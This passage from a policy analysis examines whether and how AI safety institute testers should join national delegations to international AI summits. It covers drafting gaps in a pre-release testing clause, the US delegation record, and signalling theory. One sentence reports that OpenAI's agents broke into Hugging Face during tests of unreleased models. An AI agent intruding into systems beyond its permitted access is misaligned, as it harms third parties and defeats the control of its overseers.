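Some proposals would have institute staff do more than advise. In *A Recommendation for the First Meeting of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, urged members of the Network to press their leaders to make safety the focus of international AI talks again. It argued that without a global consensus, every country would be exposed to the risks allowed by the least careful one. It thought the institutes had the expertise, credibility and access to persuade heads of state.

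The institutes might lose that credibility if they campaigned, because a government that preferred to discuss jobs or exports could dismiss an alarming test result as lobbying. The institutes also work for the ministers they would have to persuade, and a new minister can change their instructions, as Lutnick did in June 2025.

CSIS proposed that institutes keep using the summits but with a milder message, that safety increases trust and adoption. It compared safety work to a car's brakes, which let people drive faster because they know they can stop. The governments in New Delhi accepted similar language about trust, but their declaration left out dangerous capabilities. The milder message may persuade governments to listen to testers without getting them to discuss dangerous capabilities, the testers' main subject.

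*Safer together* called for a secretariat to represent the Network abroad, but advised the Network to work with the UN selectively to keep its independence and technical focus. One person from a secretariat could explain a joint test on behalf of all ten members, which would save a lot of travel, but could not say what any of their governments would accept.

Governments could also rely less on institutes. At a closed meeting of the Forum for Cooperation on AI in July 2026, participants generally agreed that independent evaluation was needed beyond the institutes, according to Tanner and colleagues. On 9 November Macron convened a remote meeting at which governments and companies backed independent evaluations, including tests for malicious use and loss of control. Non-sensitive results would go into a public directory, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Seven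 companies took part, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The French announcement gave no timetable or sanctions.

An independent evaluator could say things in public that a government scientist could not. But it would usually need an AI company's permission to test its models, might depend on that company for fees, and could not commit a state to anything. Such evaluators are more useful for checking an institute's findings than for replacing it in a delegation. The British and Japanese prime ministers, Andy Burnham and Sanae Takaichi, pointed to their own institutes' expertise in connection with Macron's meeting.

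### Four ways to involve a specialist

A government that wants a specialist's help does not have to choose between a full seat and nothing.

| Arrangement | What the specialist can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full delegate | Speak in the talks, question claims and propose wording | Takes the most time and carries the greatest risk of disclosure or political trouble |
| Adviser outside the room | Check late changes and brief the negotiator during breaks | Hears the discussion second-hand |
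| Remote support from the capital | Comment on every draft and ask colleagues to check a figure | May lack context or answer too late |
| Separate technical meeting | Agree on methods and definitions with foreign specialists | Cannot commit ministers |

Remote support is the cheapest option, but it works only if the specialist has followed the negotiation. In 1972 Smith could not give firm advice from Helsinki because he did not know enough about the talks in Moscow. A modern tester would get the question sooner but might be no better informed. Time zones can also delay an answer, since a question sent from New Delhi at 4 p.m. in February reaches Washington at 5:30 a.m.

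Holding separate technical meetings can leave specialists too cut off from ministers. Velasco and colleagues proposed that ministers and specialists meet between the annual summits to review earlier promises and prepare material for the next summit text. Ministers would then hear from testers while drafters could still use the testers' findings. The paper also recommended keeping a small core team from one summit to the next, partly because future hosts might know less about AI safety than the early ones did.

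### One clause and its gaps

Suppose a draft declaration commits states to "test advanced models before release". Most governments could sign it, but they might understand the commitment very differently.

The definition of "advanced" is the most obvious gap. Velasco and colleagues define advanced AI as systems that at least match today's best, much as the Bletchley Declaration did. Read literally, that would exempt a dangerous model as soon as a rival released a slightly better one. Regulators can instead use the amount of training computation, as the EU's AI Act does with its threshold of 10²⁵ operations. But suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ operations and another buys it and trains it with 2 × 10²⁴ more. The total, 1.1 × 10²⁵, exceeds the threshold, but the clause does not specify which company's model the state must test. The American government avoids a public threshold.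 Under an executive order of June 2026, it designates "covered frontier models" through a classified process, so other states could not check which models it had left out.

The word "test" needs a definition too. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI site, describes the same order as setting up a voluntary framework for the government to test such models. Tanner and colleagues point out that the order doesn't directly mention testing and gives no purpose for early access beyond deciding whether a model is covered. An American negotiator could cite the order as proof of compliance even if nobody had run an evaluation. A specialist working remotely would catch these problems if they saw the draft a few weeks before the summit.

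"Before release" is just as uncertain. Anthropic gave several organisations access to its unreleased Mythos model so they could secure their own systems, and a lawyer could argue either way whether that was a release. A model can also do harm before any outsider uses it, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during tests of unreleased models. One test before release may not be enough, because the model or its tools may change afterwards. *A five-step roadmap* recommends evaluations throughout a system's life, and several participants in the July dialogue wanted continuous assessment.

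The clause also gives testers no minimum time. The American order provides for up to 30 days of access before release. If three institutes each needed two weeks with a model, taking turns would require six weeks, so they would have to test at the same time or divide the work.

A specialist in the capital could raise all of this in advance. An adviser outside the negotiating room would be more useful if, on the last evening, another delegation proposed changing "release" to "public release". The change would exempt models that companies use internally or offer only to selected customers, even though the new phrase sounds clearer. The adviser could explain that to the negotiator before the vote.

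Access is harder to fix, because most states have no frontier developer and no power over a foreign one. In September 2026 the UK institute wrote that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to the company's Mythos 5.1 model. Britain could have signed the clause in good faith and then been unable to test that model. The drafters could make each state responsible only for companies on its own territory, but then other states would have to trust its tests. Any tester would notice this problem, but a full delegate could help to solve it by asking what the American test had covered and telling the other negotiators whether they could rely on the answer.

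The clause also doesn't specify who would see the results. A state could publish them, send them to other governments or keep them secret. Participants in the July dialogue suggested separating what developers should disclose to the public from what should go only to institutions and evaluators. Under Thurnherr's scheme, even the Network would not normally receive results before the model's release, so a foreign government might learn of a danger only once the model was on sale. A separate technical meeting is the best place to agree on the form of a summary, because the testers would know which details are sensitive and which are essential. For example, a result such as "three successes in ten attempts" is hard to interpret without the test conditions.

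A more usable clause might read: "Before a developer on its territory gives any outsider access to a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, each state will ensure that a qualified evaluator tests it for the dangerous capabilities listed in the annex, and will send the other signatories a summary within seven days of the test." This wording still doesn't cover internal use, and developers would probably object to the seven-day deadline. It also sets no consequence for failing the test, so a state could find that a model was dangerous, send the summary and let the company release the model the next morning. Specialists can point out that gap, but ministers have to decide whether to close it.

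### Which arrangement for which meeting

Remote support suits large summits where the text is already finished and non-binding, such as those in Paris and New Delhi, as long as staff start helping with the earliest drafts. It may also be all that a poorly funded institute can afford, and the American one has only $10 million a year. A government that expects a useful side event can send one person to it without adding them to the negotiating team.

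An adviser outside the room is a better choice for a small leaders' meeting where company executives are present or the wording is not yet settled. The G7 is one example, and the G20 may become another in 2027, when Britain holds its presidency and plans to make AI a priority. The adviser can prepare questions for the leader in the morning and check the executives' answers in the afternoon.

Testers should be full delegates when the outcome depends on a threshold, a test method or a judgement about technical evidence. The US-China talks on an incident channel and on comparing tests before release meet this condition. A mistake in those talks could cause a false alarm or a missed warning, which justifies the testing time lost by sending them. Testers would need clear instructions about what to disclose and a diplomat alongside them to handle everything else.

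Separate technical meetings suit work that takes months and does not require a minister, such as comparing scores, writing a standard report form or practising for an incident. The Network already holds such meetings alongside scientific conferences. If its members want the results to be used at a summit, they need to finish the work before the sherpas begin drafting.

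## What the make-up of a delegation shows about a state's priorities

The American record since 2023 is weak evidence on whether a government worried about frontier AI puts people who have tested it on its delegations, because outsiders do not know who attended most of the meetings. The ten meetings below include the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, spoke there for the United States, according to Tanner and colleagues.

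| Meeting | Head of the US side | US ministries or offices named | US institute staff present | Political result | Technical result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Kamala Harris | No full list | No (institute only just announced) | Declaration; testing agreement with companies | Plan for a scientific report |
| Geneva, May 2024 (with China) | Tarun Chhabra, Seth Center | White House, State, Commerce | Unknown | No joint text; public complaints from both sides | None known |
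| Seoul, May 2024 | Not listed | Not listed | Unknown | Declaration; company commitments | Intention to link the institutes |
| San Francisco, November 2024 | None (host) | Commerce, State | Yes | Mission statement for the Network | Pilot joint test |
| Paris, February 2025 | JD Vance | White House | No, according to Reuters' sources | US refused to sign | Joint test published without US participation |
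| Vancouver, July 2025 | Not listed | Not listed | Unknown | None sought | Tests of AI agents published |
| San Diego, December 2025 | None (host) | Commerce | Yes | New name for the Network | Eight areas of consensus |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Michael Kratsios | White House, State, Commerce | Unknown | US endorsed the declaration | No public account of the Network's meeting |
| Geneva, July 2026 (UN) | Katie Strickland (speaker) | White House | Unknown | Second session due in May 2027 | UN scientific panel presented its first report |
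| Talks with China, May to November 2026 | Donald Trump; Scott Bessent on AI | Treasury, State, trade representative | Unknown | Incident channel and regular dialogue agreed | None published |

The only meetings that institute staff are known to have attended are the technical ones the United States hosted in San Francisco and San Diego. Paris is the only meeting from which they were reportedly excluded, but so little is known about earlier delegations that this may not have been a change in practice.

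Whether testers attend does not predict the political results either. Britain, which had an active institute, and the United States both refused to sign the summit statement in Paris, and both endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later. Technical results came mostly from meetings that specialists ran themselves and from tests they could do at home.

The ministries represented varied more visibly. Commerce, the institute's parent department, took part in the 2024 talks with China, reportedly had its Paris trips cancelled, and rejoined the delegation in New Delhi. No Commerce official is among those named in the 2026 talks with China, which the Treasury has led. Commerce's presence in New Delhi does not show that anyone wanted to discuss dangerous capabilities, because the department also promotes American exports, which was the delegation's main business there.

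### When a choice of delegates is informative

Scholars of international relations have long studied how a government can show what it wants when others have reason to doubt its word. An act is informative if a government with different priorities would be unlikely to do the same. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, defines costly signals as "statements or actions for which the sender will pay a price" if it backs down or breaks its promise. The loss may be political, reputational or financial.

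Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, apply the idea to a harder problem, how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They describe four kinds of cost:

- A government ties its hands when it makes a public promise that it would be embarrassed to break. CSET's examples include a public commitment to test AI models.
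- It sinks a cost when it pays at once, whatever it does later, for instance by building testing facilities.
- It takes on an instalment cost when it commits itself to future payments, such as the upkeep of those facilities.
- It pays a reducible cost when it can recover some of the money by keeping its word. A government might pay a deposit into a shared testing fund and get it back as it published the tests it had promised (an invented example).

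Sending a couple of testers to a summit is a small sunk cost. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, found in experiments that all four kinds of cost tested could make a sender more credible when they were high, but only reducible costs did so when they were low. The experiments were not about AI summits, so they are only suggestive, but they give no reason to think that sending a couple of testers would make a state more credible.

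Patell and Guest also explain why sunk costs can fail as signals even when they are large. A government planning aggression gains more from being trusted than a peaceful one does, so it will incur the same costs to look peaceful. Governments at an AI summit have a similar but weaker incentive. One that wanted a reputation for caution without funding a serious testing programme could cheaply add a couple of testers to its delegation.

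A government gives up little by leaving its AI safety institute staff at home, so their absence is evidence of its priorities only if a government that ranked frontier risk high would have had little reason to do the same. The American government was three weeks into office at the Paris summit, and a government that new might well have had reason to leave them out even if it ranked frontier risk high.

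Even a convincing signal can go out of date, because the people who make decisions change, and so do their aims. Patell and Guest call this the "type shift" problem. In November 2024 the United States hosted the Network's first meeting and became its chair, which was better evidence of commitment than a seat on a delegation. Two months later a different president took office, and that evidence was of little use in predicting what he would do.

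### What governments mean and what others infer

Vance deliberately told his audience in Paris that he had not come to talk about safety. There is no similar sign that the White House meant the delegation list as a message, and it did not announce that the institute's staff were staying behind. CSET warns that not all signals are intentional. Other governments could reasonably draw conclusions from this staffing decision, but the speech was much better evidence of what the administration wanted them to think.

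States sometimes choose a delegation to send a message about something other than AI risk. UVEK and EDA's *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (2026), a set of planning papers from the Swiss departments responsible for communications and foreign affairs, describes how Switzerland prepared for the New Delhi summit. Switzerland wanted to host the next summit, and India had a say in the choice. The Swiss planned a delegation led by their president to give the bid the best chance, and budgeted 130,000 francs for the campaign, including travel and an exhibition stand. Swissinfo reported that the president, Guy Parmelin, told the other leaders in New Delhi that Switzerland was ready to host. His attendance was therefore not a measure of Swiss concern about frontier risk.

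The American choice of speaker for the UN dialogue also needs careful interpretation. All 193 member states took part, and the United States sent an adviser who spoke about adoption and economic growth. Kratsios had criticised the forum in New Delhi five months earlier, so the modest representation probably reflected the administration's view of the UN. In September the same administration sent its treasury secretary to discuss an AI incident channel with a Chinese vice premier. Anyone judging by only one of these meetings would have misjudged how seriously Washington took AI risks.

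Outsiders can often infer more about a state's priorities from its policies than from the names of its delegates. Hickok and Rotenberg predicted the American sales pitch in New Delhi without naming any delegates, based on the US AI strategy, the US withdrawal from UNESCO and federal attempts to override state AI laws. They did not predict that the United States would also endorse the summit's declaration.

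### How far one omission should change a belief

An example with invented figures shows how much the circumstances matter. Of 200 governments, half rank frontier risk low and half rank it high. Of those that rank it low, 80% leave their specialists at home. During a change of government, 40% of those that rank it high do the same, because nobody has approved the travel or the new ministers don't yet know the staff.

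That gives 80 omissions by governments that rank the risk low and 40 by governments that rank it high. If a government omits its specialists, the probability that it ranks the risk low is therefore 80 out of 120, or 67%. In settled times, governments that rank the risk high have fewer reasons to omit their specialists. If only 10% of them do so, they account for 10 omissions instead of 40, and the probability rises to 80 out of 90, or 89%.

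| | Change of government | Settled times |
|---|---|---|
| Low-priority governments that omit specialists | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| High-priority governments that omit specialists | 40 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Probability of low priority after an omission | 67% | 89% |
| Probability of low priority if specialists attend | 25% | 18% |

The first column fits Paris better. An observer who had thought it 50% likely that the administration gave frontier risk a low priority should have raised that only to about 67% after the omission there. Someone who had started at 20% would have reached only 33%.

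The New Delhi summit adds very little evidence, even though it took place in settled times, because no one has confirmed that institute staff were left out. The White House's list included no testers, but most governments name only senior people. Suppose that a government that ranks the risk low issues a list without testers 95% of the time, and one that ranks it high does so 90% of the time. An observer who was 67% confident after Paris that the government ranks the risk low would then be 68% confident.

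Two confirmed omissions in settled times would raise a 50% probability to over 98%, but only if they were independent. If the same official drew up both delegation lists, or the same travel budget limited them, the second omission would add much less. The largest uncertainty is in the inputs, because nobody can estimate the true rates without reliable attendance records, which do not exist for most AI meetings.

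The calculation also assumes that a government ranks frontier risk either high or low. A government might instead worry a great deal about AI-enabled hacking, dismiss the danger of losing control of AI systems, and oppose regulation of both.

### Better evidence than a delegation list

Several other facts reveal more about a government's priorities than the make-up of its delegation does. The ranking below gives most weight to evidence that is hard to fake, easy for outsiders to see and largely under the government's control.

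| Rank | Evidence | Why it is informative | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Budgets | An indifferent government has other uses for the money every year | The legislature may set the sum, or another agency may do the testing |
| 2 | Permanent leadership | A government that relies on an institute is unlikely to leave it without a director for long | Directors also leave for private reasons |
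| 3 | Published tests | Publication lets others check the work and may embarrass the government or a company | Some results are too dangerous to publish |
| 4 | Access to models | Testers can't assess a model they can't run | Companies partly control it |
| 5 | Instructions to negotiators | They state what the government wants from a meeting | Outsiders rarely see them, and public versions may be for show |
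| 6 | Repeated choices across meetings | A single accident can't explain a long series | The host's invitations or a shared travel budget might |

The instructions a government gives its negotiators would be the best evidence of its priorities if it published them in full. A diplomat told to get a threshold into the summit text matters more than a safety institute tester who attends but has been told to say nothing.

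By late 2026 the first three kinds of evidence suggested that the US government gave its institute a low priority. The institute had a small budget, no permanent director and no recent published reports. But its access to models had grown. Tanner and colleagues list testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, all announced in May 2026, in addition to its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Seeking three more agreements suggests that the government still had some interest in testing.

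The executive order of June 2026 suggests one way to reconcile these facts. Its voluntary scheme for early access to new models puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA in charge, while NIST, the institute's parent body, is only consulted. Tanner and colleagues found it unclear whether the scheme would use the institute's evaluations at all. The US government may therefore take some frontier risks, especially cyber-attacks, quite seriously but trust other agencies to handle them.

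If so, the Treasury's lead in the talks with China matches its role at home, and the absence of institute staff from a delegation reflects the institute's standing more than the government's view of the risk. Including a specialist from the National Security Agency would then be a better sign of concern, though the White House might not name that person in a press release.

Budgets also need careful reading, because spending is a good guide to priorities only when the things being compared cost roughly the same to do well. In the Swiss plans of December 2025, UVEK and EDA set aside about 5.4 million francs, including 85,000 for the working groups that would prepare the summit and 575,000 for communications. This difference doesn't show that the Swiss cared more about publicity than substance, since most of the working groups' sessions would be online, which costs little, and the budget doesn't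 include the salaries of the officials who do the drafting.

### What observers can check in Geneva in 2027

Switzerland will host the fifth summit at the Palexpo conference centre in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. The theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and the two priorities are prosperity for all and the safe, responsible use of AI, according to the Swiss communications office's page *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (BAKOM, 2026). The Swiss government put Fabiola Gianotti, a scientist and former director-general of the physics laboratory CERN, in charge of overall coordination (Federal Council, 2026). Her role is a political one, and she is not an AI tester.

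By the Geneva summit, the Trump administration will have been in office for almost two and a half years, so a confirmed omission of safety institute staff would fall under "settled times" in the calculation. The rank of whoever leads the American delegation is weak evidence of US priorities, because the hosts want ministers responsible for AI instead of heads of state or government, according to cash.ch's *Rösti möchte KI-Gipfel als Rahmen für Debatte in der Schweiz* (2026). Two Swiss departments, UVEK and EDA, had proposed this mainly to save money, since security and protocol for leaders would have added several million francs. If only a minister comes to Geneva after Vance went to Paris, the Swiss invitation is enough to explain the difference.

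The working groups will be more revealing. UVEK and EDA planned about five, each with online sessions and one meeting in Geneva, and wanted them to produce declarations or agreements before the summit. Blick's *Albert Rösti pocht weiter auf minimale KI-Regulierungen* (2026) reported that Rösti, the Swiss minister responsible, said he did not want to negotiate anything unfinished. If he gets his way, testers who first see the text in June will be too late again. Observers should ask for the groups' membership lists in the winter before the summit to see whether any institute has a place. The planning papers do not mention a role for the institutes, and Switzerland is not a member of the Network.

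Attendance in Geneva will be an unreliable guide to who is in a delegation. The Swiss planned the summit around AI for Good, a yearly event run by the UN's telecommunications agency that included a workshop on testing and benchmarks in 2026. They expected the event to take place in Geneva from 21 to 25 June. An American tester seen there that week might have come for AI for Good and have no contact with the delegation. The summit's official programme will be easier to check. Sponsors who pay at least 250,000 francs may provide a panellist for one session. The Federal Council has promised that sponsors' money will not affect the agenda or the political results, and anyone can count how many speakers come from sponsors and how many from safety institutes.

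Members of every group in the lower house of the Swiss parliament want the AI summit to focus on extreme risks and produce verifiable results instead of non-binding statements of intent, according to Swissinfo's *La Suisse doit placer les risques au coeur du sommet sur l'IA*. One of them, Gerhard Andrey of the Greens, wrote in Inside IT's *Parldigi direkt* that developers still largely test their own models. He wants the country's National Test Institute for Cybersecurity to become an independent testing body for AI. He also says that the Federal Council, after some hesitation, now recommends that parliament accept the motion. Whether Switzerland funds such a body will show more about its priorities than the motion does.

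Rösti aims for a joint declaration that governments would develop further at the 2028 summit in the United Arab Emirates. If the declaration specifies which models governments will test, for what and by when, observers can check in 2028 which governments have run those tests. A promise of only "trustworthy" AI would give them nothing to check, regardless of who was in the delegations.
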